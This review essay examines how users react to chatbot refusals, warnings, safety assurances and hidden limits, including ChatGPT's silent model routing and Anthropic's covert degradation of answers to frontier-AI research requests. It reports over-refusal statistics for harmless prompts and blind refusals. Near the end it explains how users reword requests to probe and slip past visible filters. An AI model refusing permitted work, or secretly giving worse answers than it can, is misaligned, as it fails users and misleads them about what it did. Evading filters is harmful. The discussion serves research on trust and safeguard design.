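Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare language models by asking a question, reading replies from two models, and voting for the better one or declaring a tie. Users write their own questions, whereas people in experiments usually ask ones that a researcher has chosen. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, used 49,938 of these comparisons, each with a single question and two replies, to study how users voted on refusals.

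To find the refusals, Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train a classifier, which then labelled the rest. The classifier was right on 88% of the replies held back for testing. It separated ethical refusals, which cite law, morals or safety, from technical ones, in which the model lacks some ability or information, such as the current price of gold. It also identified disclaimers, in which the model attempts the task but adds a reservation.

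| Kind of reply | Share of all replies | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Answer with a technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

In some matchups, both replies were refusals, which probably explains many of the ties. Against a normal answer, ethical refusals won 4% of the time and technical refusals 13%. After adjusting for the models and the length and relevance of the replies, Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, and a technical refusal by 21.

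One explanation is that an ethical refusal implies a judgement of the person asking, while a technical refusal only indicates a limitation. In *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, Zappavigna (2025) analysed the language of chatbot refusals and found that they often open with an apology but then tend to raise the moral stakes. A user who asked for a rude joke may feel lectured.

The votes can't confirm that explanation, because ethical and technical refusals follow different questions and the regression doesn't adjust for topic. Someone who asks for a rude joke may be more disappointed by a refusal than someone who asks for the price of gold. Arena voters also choose to take part, and some may enjoy seeing what a model can be talked into, so they may be less patient with refusals than most people.

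Voters penalized some refusals less than others. Ethical refusals that were one standard deviation longer had a 9-point higher chance of winning. Across all replies, the same extra length went with an increase of about 8 points, so the difference may reflect a preference for long replies rather than for explanations. Refusals that stayed closer to the wording of the question also did slightly better.

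Voters were a little more forgiving of ethical refusals when the request was clearly harmful. These refusals won 11% of the time when OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the request and 7% when it had not. They did best on requests flagged as hate speech (17%, though there were only 41 of these) and illegal activity (15%), but even there they lost at least twice as often as they won. Refusals of requests flagged as violent won just 5% of the time.

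Research on robots suggests one reason voters might object more to refusals of minor requests. In *Tact in Noncompliance*, Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) showed 58 people videos of a humanoid robot teaching two students to play Battleship. After one student leaves the room, the other asks the robot either for a hint on how to win or to check the absent student's wallet for money. The robot either gently asks whether the student should be asking for that or says outright that the request is wrong.

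The robot became clearly less likeable in only one of the four combinations, when it rebuked the student for wanting a hint. The gentle question did not clearly make it less likeable, even in response to the wallet request, although viewers found the question too polite in that case. Jackson and colleagues therefore advise designers to err on the side of mildness. Mott, Smith and colleagues (2025) later tested the principle with 200 online participants. Their results supported an earlier finding that robots should match a rebuke to the offence, but without using the full range of human reprimands.

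### How often models refuse harmless requests

A chatbot can offend innocent users by refusing harmless requests. In Pasch's data, 70% of ethical refusals were replies to requests that the moderation tool had not flagged, such as light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. These refusals made up about 1,900 of nearly 100,000 replies, or just under 2%. This is a rough estimate of the false-positive rate, because the tool can miss harmful requests and the classifier that found the refusals also makes mistakes.

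Benchmarks can give much higher figures. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* cites one on which the model Qwen2-VL completely refused 23.4% of harmless prompts. It also cites a test in which a version of Llama 3.1 wrongly declined 57% of factual questions that had answers. The second figure isn't evidence about safety filters, because the test was about whether models invent facts, and a model can avoid that by saying it doesn't know.

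All these figures are for models well behind the current ones, and a developer can change the refusal rate quickly, as Anthropic did when it narrowed the biology filter on Fable 5. The rate also depends on who is asking, so a useful measurement for a current model would give separate rates for ordinary requests in different fields and for prompts chosen because they look dangerous.

### Disliking a reply and distrusting its maker

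In *Let Them Down Easy!*, participants answered ten questions about each reply, none of them about trust in the chatbot or the company behind it. The question on transparency comes closest, and a hidden refusal scored well on it. Arena votes are even weaker evidence about trust, because a voter who picks the other reply may think the refusal was dishonest or may simply have wanted what they asked for.

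*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* reports an experiment that measured opinions of both an AI system and its individual replies. Each of the 599 participants read 18 questions with the system's replies. The system refused zero, two or four of the questions, and its other replies were a mix of true and false answers. Participants rated their satisfaction with unexplained refusals at about 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. They were more satisfied with false answers, even though they rated those as less accurate than true ones.

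At the end, participants rated the system as a whole on qualities such as trustworthiness, reliability and likeability. The systems that refused scored about the same as the one that never did, so for most participants, even intense dislike of a reply did not worsen their opinion of the system. The exception was people who strongly prefer definite answers, who rated the refusing systems about 0.4 points lower on the five-point scale.

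This is the best evidence here that users can be dissatisfied with a system without trusting it less, but it has limited relevance to safety refusals because the system never objected to a request on ethical grounds. When it gave a reason, it cited too little information or conflicting sources. Arena voters penalized ethical refusals much more than technical ones, so a system that refused for moral reasons might have lost more goodwill. The overall score also combined trust with likeability and usefulness, so a small fall in trust might not show up in it.

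The same experiment casts doubt on the common remedy of explaining refusals. Giving a reason raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.2 to 1.9 when there were two refusals, but only from 1.2 to 1.4 when there were four, and the smaller increase could easily be chance. If this also holds for safety refusals, a company can't make up for an overactive filter by explaining each mistake. However, the explanations were very short and used the same two reasons throughout, so people may have grown tired of the repetition.

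Participants in these experiments also had nothing at stake. Those who imagined being a science teacher, for example, had no class waiting, and the researchers couldn't check whether participants stayed in character. Participants may have exaggerated their frustration because the survey asked about it eight times. Real users with urgent needs could react more strongly, or they could be more forgiving if the chatbot had helped them many times before.

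*Beyond the Single Turn* comes closer to real use. It reports a survey of 32 people who had used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, followed by interviews with 16 of them. Of the 32 users, 13 had met refusals while looking for help. The interviews suggest that a refusal's effect depends partly on what the user expected and on what happens afterwards, neither of which a rating of a single reply can capture.

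In the survey, users and professionals rated examples of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Users gave an average rating of 3.6, just on the harmful side of the midpoint, and professionals gave 4.1. Overall, the two groups expected the effects to be better in the long term than in the first few hours. The sample was small, opinions varied widely, and many of the examples came from news stories and Reddit posts, which mostly describe bad experiences. If the difference between short-term and long-term effects is real, a rating collected straight after a refusal will make it look worse than one collected a month later.

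### People the refusal protects

Many refusals protect someone other than the person asking, and that third party doesn't get to vote on them. *Let Them Down Easy!* included a question about recovering deleted messages from a phone. In the innocent version, a relative wanted help recovering family photos and messages, while in the malicious version the participant wanted to expose someone else's private conversations. Participants in both roles could report their frustration, but no one was assigned the role of the phone's owner.

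Low ratings from requesters are therefore poor evidence that a refusal was wrong. A chatbot that refused only blackmailers would still get low ratings from them. The participants playing malicious characters also preferred full answers, so a developer who only maximised user ratings would end up helping malicious users. Ratings are more informative about innocent requests, where a refusal often protects nobody and may mainly annoy the requester.

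Some refusals to help people break rules also protect nobody. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* cites research on "blind refusal", in which models refuse to help people get around rules whether the rules are just, unjust or absurd. A company could defend such a refusal as protecting a third party only if the rule itself protected one.

Bystanders can react very differently to a refusal than requesters do. In *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction*, Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2025) asked 55 people recruited through two US naval research centres to read about two warehouse robots. A worker orders each robot to put a pallet where it would block an emergency exit. One robot obeys, and the other refuses and explains why.

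Participants rated the robot that refused as more trustworthy (3.8 versus 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 5). They were also more willing to rely on it (4.4 versus 2.9 on a seven-point scale), though they found it somewhat less predictable. Unlike most studies of chatbot refusals, this one measured trust directly, and it found that a safeguard increased trust.

However, the participants had not given the order themselves, and they knew the robot was right about the exit. A chatbot user who gets a refusal usually can't see any danger, and often there isn't any. Briggs and Wasylyshyn suspect that a robot that refused for mistaken reasons might earn less trust than one that always obeyed, and they have begun collecting data to test this.

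## Experiments on warnings and assurances

Many people learn about an AI system's risks and safeguards from banners in the chat window, small print or company announcements. Warnings describe a danger that users still face, such as a chatbot's mistakes, while assurances describe a protection, such as a filter or an outside inspection. The two overlap, because a company that announces a filter against biological weapons also reveals that its model might help someone build one. But they could affect trust quite differently, and researchers who study AI have tested warnings far more often than assurances.

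### Warnings about chatbots

The largest of these tests concerns sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label. A second saw a banner that read "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and a fourth saw the same warning with an added statement that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

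Ibrahim and colleagues found that the plain AI label had no detectable effect, while the two explicit warnings slightly lowered trust. They lowered both moral trust (roughly, the belief that the chatbot is honest and well-meaning; d = -0.18 and -0.16) and performance trust (the belief that it is competent and reliable; d = -0.11 for each warning). Here d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, d = -0.18 means that the average person who saw the warning trusted the chatbot about as much as someone at the 43rd percentile of the group with no label.

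The longer warning, which included a claim about damaged relationships, reduced trust no more than the shorter one. The fall in trust was justified, because the chatbot was following instructions to take the user's side. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people trusted a flattering chatbot more than one that didn't flatter them, so the warnings probably removed trust that the chatbot had gained by flattery.

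But the warnings did little to protect people from the flattery. Participants who saw them were about as sure that they had been in the right as those who didn't, and no more willing to apologise or make amends. They also felt just as understood by the chatbot, which may be why its advice still influenced them. The difference between the warnings' effects on trust and on influence is less clear than the paper's title suggests, though. The explicit warnings changed people's belief that they were in the right by d = -0.08 and -0.09, which could be chance but is close to the -0.11 for performance trust. The researchers had decided before the study to call a warning ineffective only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 or more, and the data did not rule that out for this belief.

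Longer warnings can lower trust further. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, a study of health advice, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups. One group saw only a standard disclaimer, "AI can make mistakes", at the bottom of the screen. The other four first read a series of cards that each named a risk, explained it and gave an example of a bad answer. In one example, a user mentions a partner and plans for a family, and the chatbot assumes the partner is a husband. Two groups read about the risks of language models in general, and two about risks specific to health. Within each pair, one group also read how language models work and why this leads to the risks. All five groups then saw the same five health conversations and rated their trust in AI assistants for health information.

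Trust averaged 3.13 out of 5 with the disclaimer and 2.73 with the cards. Zhou and colleagues also asked how confident people were in deciding when to rely on AI. In this table, an asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant.

| Comparison | Trust (d) | Confidence about when to rely on AI (d) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any cards, compared with the disclaimer | -0.45 | -0.14* |
| Health-specific cards, compared with general ones | -0.26 | +0.06* |
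| Cards that explain how models work, compared with cards that don't | -0.21* | -0.06* |

The cards made people trust AI less without making them more confident about when to use it. One participant concluded, "It feel like AI can not be trusted". Many participants wrote that they should verify important information, but few said what they would check or how.

Even so, the cards seem to have reduced trust mainly for particular uses and among particular people. After reading them, people leaned less towards chatbots and more towards ordinary web search for medical questions and for help in living with a condition or impairment. They preferred the chatbot for companionship whatever they had read. The cards also had the most effect on people who knew least about language models, who trusted the models most without the cards. The cards therefore seem to have corrected excessive trust, although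 the knowledge test had only two questions and some participants misread the cards. One participant, after seeing an example in which the chatbot mentioned a user's age, inferred that "it's collecting data unknowingly".

The larger effect may be partly due to the work the cards required. Participants had to wait five seconds on each card, rate its importance and write down their thoughts, while the disclaimer group did none of this. A banner that people barely glance at would probably have less effect.

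Warnings about AI in general may also weaken trust in safeguards. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, a study mainly about wording, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 people excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks, including a claim that AI may soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, these readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. Another 718 people read neutral articles that either did or did not describe AI as if it were human, and this wording made little or no difference.

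Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors to measure how many times better the data fit a change in participants' views than no change. The factor was about 147,000 for views on AI's effect on society and 37 for views on safety testing. The second result is weaker than it looks, because participants answered different questions about testing before and after the reading, always in the same order. The second set of questions may have led to more pessimistic answers, which could explain some of the fall.

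If the fall is real, a company that stresses how dangerous its model could be may weaken public confidence in its own tests. The readers seem to have become more pessimistic about safety, but they did not become more willing to hold developers responsible for harm.

### More caution, same trust

All of these participants read their warnings in a single session. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) instead followed 45 frequent chatbot users for two weeks as they used a browser extension that checks replies from ChatGPT and Claude. By default, a model from a different company reads each reply, and a small marker underneath shows whether that model found a problem, such as overconfidence or a possibly invented fact. The extension ran in both weeks but showed the markers only in the second, when it flagged 44% of replies.

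Users' ratings of chatbots' correctness fell from 4.07 to 3.87 out of 5, while their overall trust fell only slightly, from 3.27 to 3.20. Of the 45 users, 38 said they had become more cautious but still found AI useful. This is roughly how people should react when they learn that a useful tool makes more mistakes than they thought.

Although the average trust rating was stable, some users' attitudes changed. Two to three weeks later, 19 of the 32 people whose trust rating had stayed the same described being more cautious or critical. Others had started to trust some answers more. One said the extension made them "feel more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged". Users also reported doing less checking themselves in the second week, although only the decline in seeking alternative viewpoints was statistically significant. Relying on the extension in this way is risky because,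 in a test on 100 conversations, it agreed with a human annotator about whether there was a problem only 75% of the time.

The extension resembles a safeguard more than a warning label does, because users can watch it work and see its mistakes. Participants rated some of its flags and called a third of those unhelpful, yet 43 of the 45 found the tool useful overall. Perhaps they were tolerant because the extension takes nothing away and mostly flags problems with the chatbot, whereas a refusal stops the user and may feel like an accusation. It may also have helped that the extension came from university researchers rather than the chatbot's maker. But the study had no control group, and participants could earn $100 or more, so their enthusiasm deserves some scepticism.

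### Certificates for AI

A certificate lets a company vouch for its system without describing any danger, unlike a notice about a filter. Zhou and colleagues summarise two experiments from 2026 in which such assurances raised trust. In Pfeuffer's experiment, trustworthiness labels on AI products increased people's trust in the products and their intention to use them. In the experiment by Wischnewski and colleagues, a certificate raised people's trust before they used a system but also made them less vigilant. A company could easily welcome the extra trust and overlook the reduced vigilance, which is a problem if the certified system still makes mistakes.

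Other experiments found no effect. Hou and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Dorsch and Deroy, in which labels that called a car's AI trustworthy or reliable made no overall difference to people's judgements. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which AI certification labels had no effect on trust. The paper also describes a proposed tipping point that might explain the mixed results, with labels raising people's trust in a system only if the system is below a certain level of trustworthiness.

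*Formal verification for robo-advisors* is about an unusually strong assurance, a mathematical proof that software which invests people's money behaves as specified. Its subtitle is "Irrelevant for subjective end-user trust, yet decisive for investment behavior?" If the answer is yes, a questionnaire could miss the proof's effect on how much money people let the software invest.

The effect of a label may also depend on who issues it. In the interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), interviewees disagreed about whether developers should certify their own systems, and one wanted a central authority so that "not everyone is allowed to make up their own label". In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), whether users accepted labels on AI-generated images on social media depended largely on their trust in the platform and its labelling system, and mislabelled images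 could easily damage that trust. A company with a poor reputation may therefore gain little from issuing its own assurances.

### Privacy notices and bulletproof glass

The clearest evidence that an assurance can backfire comes from marketing. Brough, Norton and colleagues (2022) studied privacy notices, in which companies set legally enforceable limits on how they will use customers' data, in *The Bulletproof Glass Effect*. The title refers to how bulletproof glass can make people feel vulnerable even though it protects them. In Ohio State's *Online privacy notices*, Norton says that companies expect such notices to make customers feel more secure, but that formal notices can reduce both trust and interest in buying.

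| Study | Finding |
|---|---|
| 1 | Most managers expected a privacy notice to make customers feel more secure |
| 2, 3 and 5 | Notices lowered trust and interest in buying, even when they emphasised real protection |
| 4 | The harm disappeared when people already had a reason to distrust the company |
| 5 and 6 | The harm disappeared when the notice included a sign of goodwill |
| 6 | Without a sign of goodwill, a notice did harm even if it mentioned no worrying use of data |
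| 7 | Both a notice and a conspicuous lack of privacy information lowered the intention to buy |

The research included five online experiments and a field experiment with real customers. Beck and Sanwal's article about the research, also titled *The Bulletproof Glass Effect*, reports that the field experiment varied how visible the notice was and that a prominent notice could drive customers away. This makes it harder to dismiss the effect as one that appears only in survey answers.

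Study 4 fits the explanation that a safeguard reveals a hazard, because people who already suspect a danger learn little from a notice about it. Beck and Sanwal say the notices help distrustful customers, but Brough and colleagues report in their abstract only that the harm did not occur. Study 6 fits the explanation less well, since the notice mentioned nothing alarming. Perhaps the legal form alone made people uneasy, because companies usually write contracts about things that could go wrong. An AI company's formal usage policy might have a similar effect on customers who had not thought about misuse.

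The sign of goodwill was a short statement such as "We care about protecting your privacy!" In Study 5, people who saw a notice with such a statement were more interested in buying than people who saw no notice. This result fits poorly with signaling theory, because an insincere company can write the same six words for free. It is also a poor model for AI developers, since the statement raises trust without making the company more trustworthy. In the interview with Beck and Sanwal, the researchers caution that goodwill statements may not work equally well on all customers. The statements may fail or backfire for a company with a history of broken promises.

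Study 7 suggests that omitting a privacy notice can also backfire, at least once people realize it is missing. According to *Psychology of Privacy*, a set of teaching notes, Apple made privacy labels compulsory in its App Store in December 2020, so shoppers now have reason to expect one. Brough and colleagues predict that as transparency rules spread, a missing notice will stand out more, while the notices themselves will become routine and attract less attention. If that also holds for AI, a developer that published no system card would have attracted little attention when system cards were rare, but would seem secretive once all its rivals published them.

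Earlier research found some benefits from privacy assurances. *Privacy*, an online marketing textbook, lists a 2002 study in which privacy seals improved people's opinion of a company and made them more willing to share information. It also lists a study in which privacy statements strengthened people's belief in a company's goodwill and integrity but did not make them more likely to buy. Brough and colleagues' results therefore show that an honest notice can lower trust, but not that it usually does.

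### Precautions against phone masts

In their 2005 experiments on mobile-phone radiation, Wiedemann and Schütz studied a similar question about public authorities. People who read about official precautions felt more threatened in one experiment and had less trust in public health protection in the other. The researchers also told some participants that scientists disagreed about whether current protection was sufficient. This made no difference to fear or trust in either experiment, so people seemed to react to the precautions rather than to the admission of doubt.

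The texts may have made the precautions sound more worrying than necessary. In one version, an international commission stated that the current limits protected the public adequately, then recommended keeping exposure as low as possible in a sentence that began with "Nevertheless". A reader could reasonably wonder why the commission wanted more protection if there was already enough. An AI company raises the same doubt if it calls a model safe and then announces emergency restrictions on it.

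Later studies confirmed that precautions increase perceived risk, but not that they reduce trust. Wiedemann, Thalmann and colleagues (2006) surveyed 639 people at two Swiss universities for *The Impacts of Precautionary Measures and the Disclosure of Scientific Uncertainty*. They found that precautions increased perceived risk and did not increase trust. *The Public's Reactions to Precaution* (Böhmert, 2018), a doctoral thesis that reviews this research, reports that the precautions did not lower trust either.

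The original result on trust was weak because it came from only 84 people, about 42 on each side of the comparison. Groups that small can reliably detect only differences of about d = 0.6 or more. The published statistics imply that trust fell by about half a standard deviation, which is a large effect for one added sentence. When a small study finds a large effect and a much larger study finds none, the first result was probably exaggerated or a fluke. The still larger 2026 experiment by Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues also found no fall in trust.

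The evidence on perceived risk is much better. Wiedemann, Schuetz and colleagues tested precautionary information on 3,902 students in nine countries in *When Precaution Creates Misunderstandings* (2013). *A systematic review of health risk communication about EMFs from wireless technologies* (Boehmert, Freudenstein and Wiedemann, 2020) covered 27 studies and found inconsistent effects on trust, but was clearer about perceived risk. Boehmert and colleagues found that precautionary information raised the perceived risk of mobile phones by 0.16 and of masts by 0.17, in units almost identical to d. The average person who had read about precautions would therefore perceive more risk than about 56% or 57% of people who had not.

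A rise that small may have no practical consequences. In Böhmert's own experiments, precautionary advice did not make people more anxious, nor did it make them report more symptoms when they believed that a fake Wi-Fi antenna was exposing them to radiation. But the average also combines opposite reactions, so a message can reassure many people and still raise the average level of concern. Böhmert describes a British survey about official advice on mobile phones in which, for each recommended precaution, 40% to 50% of people said it made them more concerned and 20% to 30% said it made them less concerned.

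In Böhmert's experiments, the advice mainly raised the perceived risk among people who were not generally anxious, though the pattern varied with how he asked about risk. Similarly, Brough and colleagues found that notices did not harm trust when people were already distrustful. In British focus groups, by contrast, people who were already concerned tended to worry about the precautions, while some who had paid little attention to the risk found them reassuring. Given these conflicting findings, nobody can yet predict with confidence who would be alarmed by an announcement about an AI safeguard.

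Böhmert also tried to prevent the rise in perceived risk by adding explanations. Telling some participants that the authorities were giving the advice to help people who were concerned made no difference. Others read why the precautions reduced exposure, and then thought using a phone without them was riskier. Similarly, a convincing explanation of how a filter prevents harm could make an AI model without one seem more dangerous. That might be a problem for a company that wants to look safe, but the public would be better informed if such models really are more dangerous.

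### From these studies to AI safeguards

The AI experiments on warnings are weak evidence of how people react to safeguards. Ibrahim and colleagues told participants that a chatbot might flatter them, then let it flatter them. People who read that a filter blocks flattery would learn about the same weakness, but they would also have reason to think somebody had dealt with it, so their trust might fall less, or even rise.

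Privacy notices and rules about phone masts are closer parallels because they involve protection. A privacy notice limits what a company may do to its customers, and a rule about masts protects local residents from a possible hazard. But a filter against biological weapons protects the public from a few of the company's customers, and the rest may feel accused. Neither set of experiments could detect this resentment, so they may underestimate how badly some users would react to the announcement of a filter. People who never use the system, however, might welcome a filter because it would protect them without inconveniencing them.

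Experiments that announce a real AI safeguard and measure distrust are still scarce. A simple one could separate the effects of the danger and the filter by randomly showing people one of four announcements, such as these invented ones:

| | No filter mentioned | Filter announced |
|---|---|---|
| No danger mentioned | "Our new model is better at biology." | "Our new model is better at biology. A filter blocks some questions." |
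| Danger mentioned | "Our new model is better at biology. It could help someone make a weapon." | "Our new model is better at biology. It could help someone make a weapon, so a filter blocks some questions." |

If the filter lowered trust only when the announcement did not mention the danger, it would probably be alerting people to a hazard they had not thought of. If it lowered trust in both cases, the cause would more likely be suspicion of the company's motives or resentment of the limit. If it raised trust among people who had read about the danger, the company would have a good reason to explain the danger and the filter together.

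Researchers would need about 540 people in each group, or more than 2,100 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one on fear of phone masts. They should also ask separately about trust in the model and trust in the company, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues asked only about the chatbot.

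## Hidden limits in ChatGPT and Claude Fable 5

Most experiments on refusals and warnings test safeguards that users can see. OpenAI used less visible safeguards in ChatGPT in September 2025, as did Anthropic in Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Each company had described its safeguard in a public document but did not tell users when it affected a particular answer. When users found out, many accused the companies of acting in secret.

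### ChatGPT's safety routing

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI published *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, a plan for the next 120 days that dealt mostly with people who turn to ChatGPT in distress. ChatGPT already had a router that chose between fast chat models and slower reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. OpenAI wrote that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected". In its tests, reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently than other models and had been harder to manipulate.

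OpenAI announced the plan publicly, and the technology press covered it the same day. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI previews new safety features for ChatGPT* (2025) explained the routing in some detail. But most people who use ChatGPT presumably don't read OpenAI's announcements or the technology press.

Later that month, people who had chosen GPT-4o, an older model with devoted users, noticed that another model was answering some of their messages. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced on 28 September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI had started testing the routing system. He said it applied when conversations touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". The system judged each message separately, and any switch was temporary. ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked.

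This sounded broader than the plan of 2 September. A person who is grieving for a pet or writing a sad story is raising an emotional topic but is not necessarily in acute distress. OpenAI had promised to route "some sensitive conversations" and had mentioned distress only as an example, which left some room for a broader policy. But a reader of the plan would probably have expected an emergency measure. The plan had also mentioned only reasoning models as destinations, while Turley said that a message might go to GPT-5 too.

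According to Nield in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, users could see which model they had picked, but it wasn't very clear when ChatGPT had used another one. They also couldn't turn this routing off. Asking ChatGPT which model was active was a weak check, since users had to suspect a switch before asking. The system also judged each message separately, so a neutral question about the model might have gone back to the default model even if the previous answer had come from a different one.

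Many of the angriest users were paying customers. One complained of "a model picker that's now basically UI theater", and Nield compared the mood to that of adults who have to watch television with parental controls on when no children are in the house. These complaints combine several of the proposed reasons for distrust. Users had lost a choice that the product still appeared to offer, some felt OpenAI was treating them as fragile, and they didn't know when their replies were being switched to another model. A notice on each switched reply would have ended the secrecy, but users still wouldn't have got the model they had chosen.

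Users were right to suspect that the model picker no longer reliably showed which model was answering. But some also thought OpenAI had never mentioned the routing, when it had announced the plan almost four weeks before Turley's explanation. Others suspected OpenAI of saving money, which was probably wrong too, at least when it sent their messages to reasoning models, since these generally do more computing for each answer. Reddit threads can't show how many users held each view. The later analysis of posts from the Keep4o campaign is better suited to that question.

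In September, OpenAI explained the system but did not offer an off switch or an automatic notice. On 13 February 2026, it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, which ended disputes over switching away from that model. OpenAI retired several other models the same day, so this was not clearly a response to the complaints. The retirement did not settle whether a company should override a user's choice of model without telling them.

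### The fourth safeguard in Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In its launch post, Anthropic said it would discuss each of the model's new safeguards, then described three sets of classifiers, which covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user got a notice. Anthropic said that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback.

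The launch post left out a fourth safeguard. Anthropic described it on page 13 of the model's 319-page system card, the document in which it reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The safeguard applied to requests for help developing frontier models, the most capable AI models. Such requests might concern training software, systems that spread training over many computers, or the design of specialised chips.

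In the original passage, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic wrote that this safeguard would "not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would not fall back to another model. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful by changing the request or adjusting the model itself. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It expected little effect on anything except frontier AI development, according to a fuller quotation in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the system card, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

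The hidden limit Anthropic had planned was arguably worse for trust than a silent switch to a weaker model, which would have resembled ChatGPT's routing. After a silent switch, the user at least gets the best answer the weaker model can give. Under the hidden limit, the stronger model gave a worse answer than it could have, and the user had every reason to think it was the best it could give. Some reporters, including Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, mistakenly described the limit as a silent switch.

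Anthropic said it limited this kind of work because other developers might build equally dangerous systems without adequate safeguards. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but the companies it worried about most were also the most willing to break them. In February it had accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026). After the backlash, a spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the limit was also meant to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips.

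### What the critics objected to

The backlash began within hours of the release. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that it came both from open-source researchers, who often criticise Anthropic, and from AI safety experts, who usually side with it. The critics had different complaints, and a simple notice would have satisfied only some of them.

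Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds openly available models, objected mainly to the deception. In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an essay for his newsletter Interconnects, he accepted the visible filters, which he said could be frustrating but were consistent of Anthropic and within its rights. But he called a model that becomes less intelligent without the user's knowledge "categorically misaligned AI", meaning AI that works against the people it is supposed to serve. He said he could no longer trust the best model in the world for his own job.

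Anthropic's system card gives this objection some support. Among the dangers of a misaligned model, the company includes Claude undermining research at other AI developers, though it rates the model's overall risk of this kind as very low. Yet Anthropic used the hidden limit to make Claude less useful to other developers without telling them. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz noted this tension, although he thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep rivals from using its model.

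Lambert also doubted Anthropic's motive. The company had built a classifier that openly routed biology questions to Opus 4.8, so he asked why it had not built one for AI research. He concluded that the measure had more to do with protecting Anthropic's competitive position than with safety.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, was more concerned about the damage to AI safety in general. In a post that Goldman quoted, Ball called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". If he is right, the hidden limit could lower trust in unrelated safeguards, including those of other companies, because people who see one safety measure protect a company's market have a reason to suspect the same motive behind others. This is plausible, but one well-informed observer's prediction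 doesn't show that public opinion changed.

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected to the imbalance of power created when Anthropic used its best model for its own frontier research while limiting the model's help with everyone else's. He proposed, in a statement Willison quoted in full, that the leading company ban itself from using its top model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. Howard claimed that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing, but this doesn't quite follow, because a rival with access to the model could overtake the leader and push the frontier forward. Howard didn't favour slowing AI development himself, but argued that a company that does should slow its own work first.

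A notice in the chat window would not address Howard's complaint or that of Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee who had helped lead its effort to build an AI scientist. Goldman quotes Neyshabur's view that concentrating these abilities in one company slows scientific progress. Will Brown, research lead at the AI company Prime Intellect, took the limit as an insult, telling *Wired* it felt as if Anthropic didn't trust anybody else to do AI research. Refusals can make individual users feel accused in a similar way, but Brown felt the distrust was aimed at his entire profession.

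Some reactions were favorable. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies AI, praised the model's performance in his review without dwelling on the restrictions. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, was also enthusiastic about the model, though he called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch," referring to filters that users could see.

### Why Anthropic hid the limit

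Anthropic backed down late on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the release. It said that requests about frontier AI development would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as cybersecurity and biology requests already did, and that developers who connect their own software to Claude would receive a reason for each refusal. The company said "We made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) gives Anthropic's explanation for making the safeguard invisible. People can probe a visible safeguard for weak points, so the developer has to make it robust, which takes time. A developer can target an invisible safeguard more narrowly. Anthropic chose an invisible one so that it could release the model quickly with very few false positives.

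Probing works because the user learns from each notice that the filter caught a particular wording. Someone who wants forbidden help can reword the request until no notice appears, and then knows that the answer is genuine. Suppose, with invented figures, that each rewording has a 10% chance of getting past the filter, independently of the others. After 20 attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. To bring that down to 10%, the developer would have to cut the chance for each attempt to about 0.5%. The usual way to do this quickly is to block more requests that look similar, most of which are harmless.

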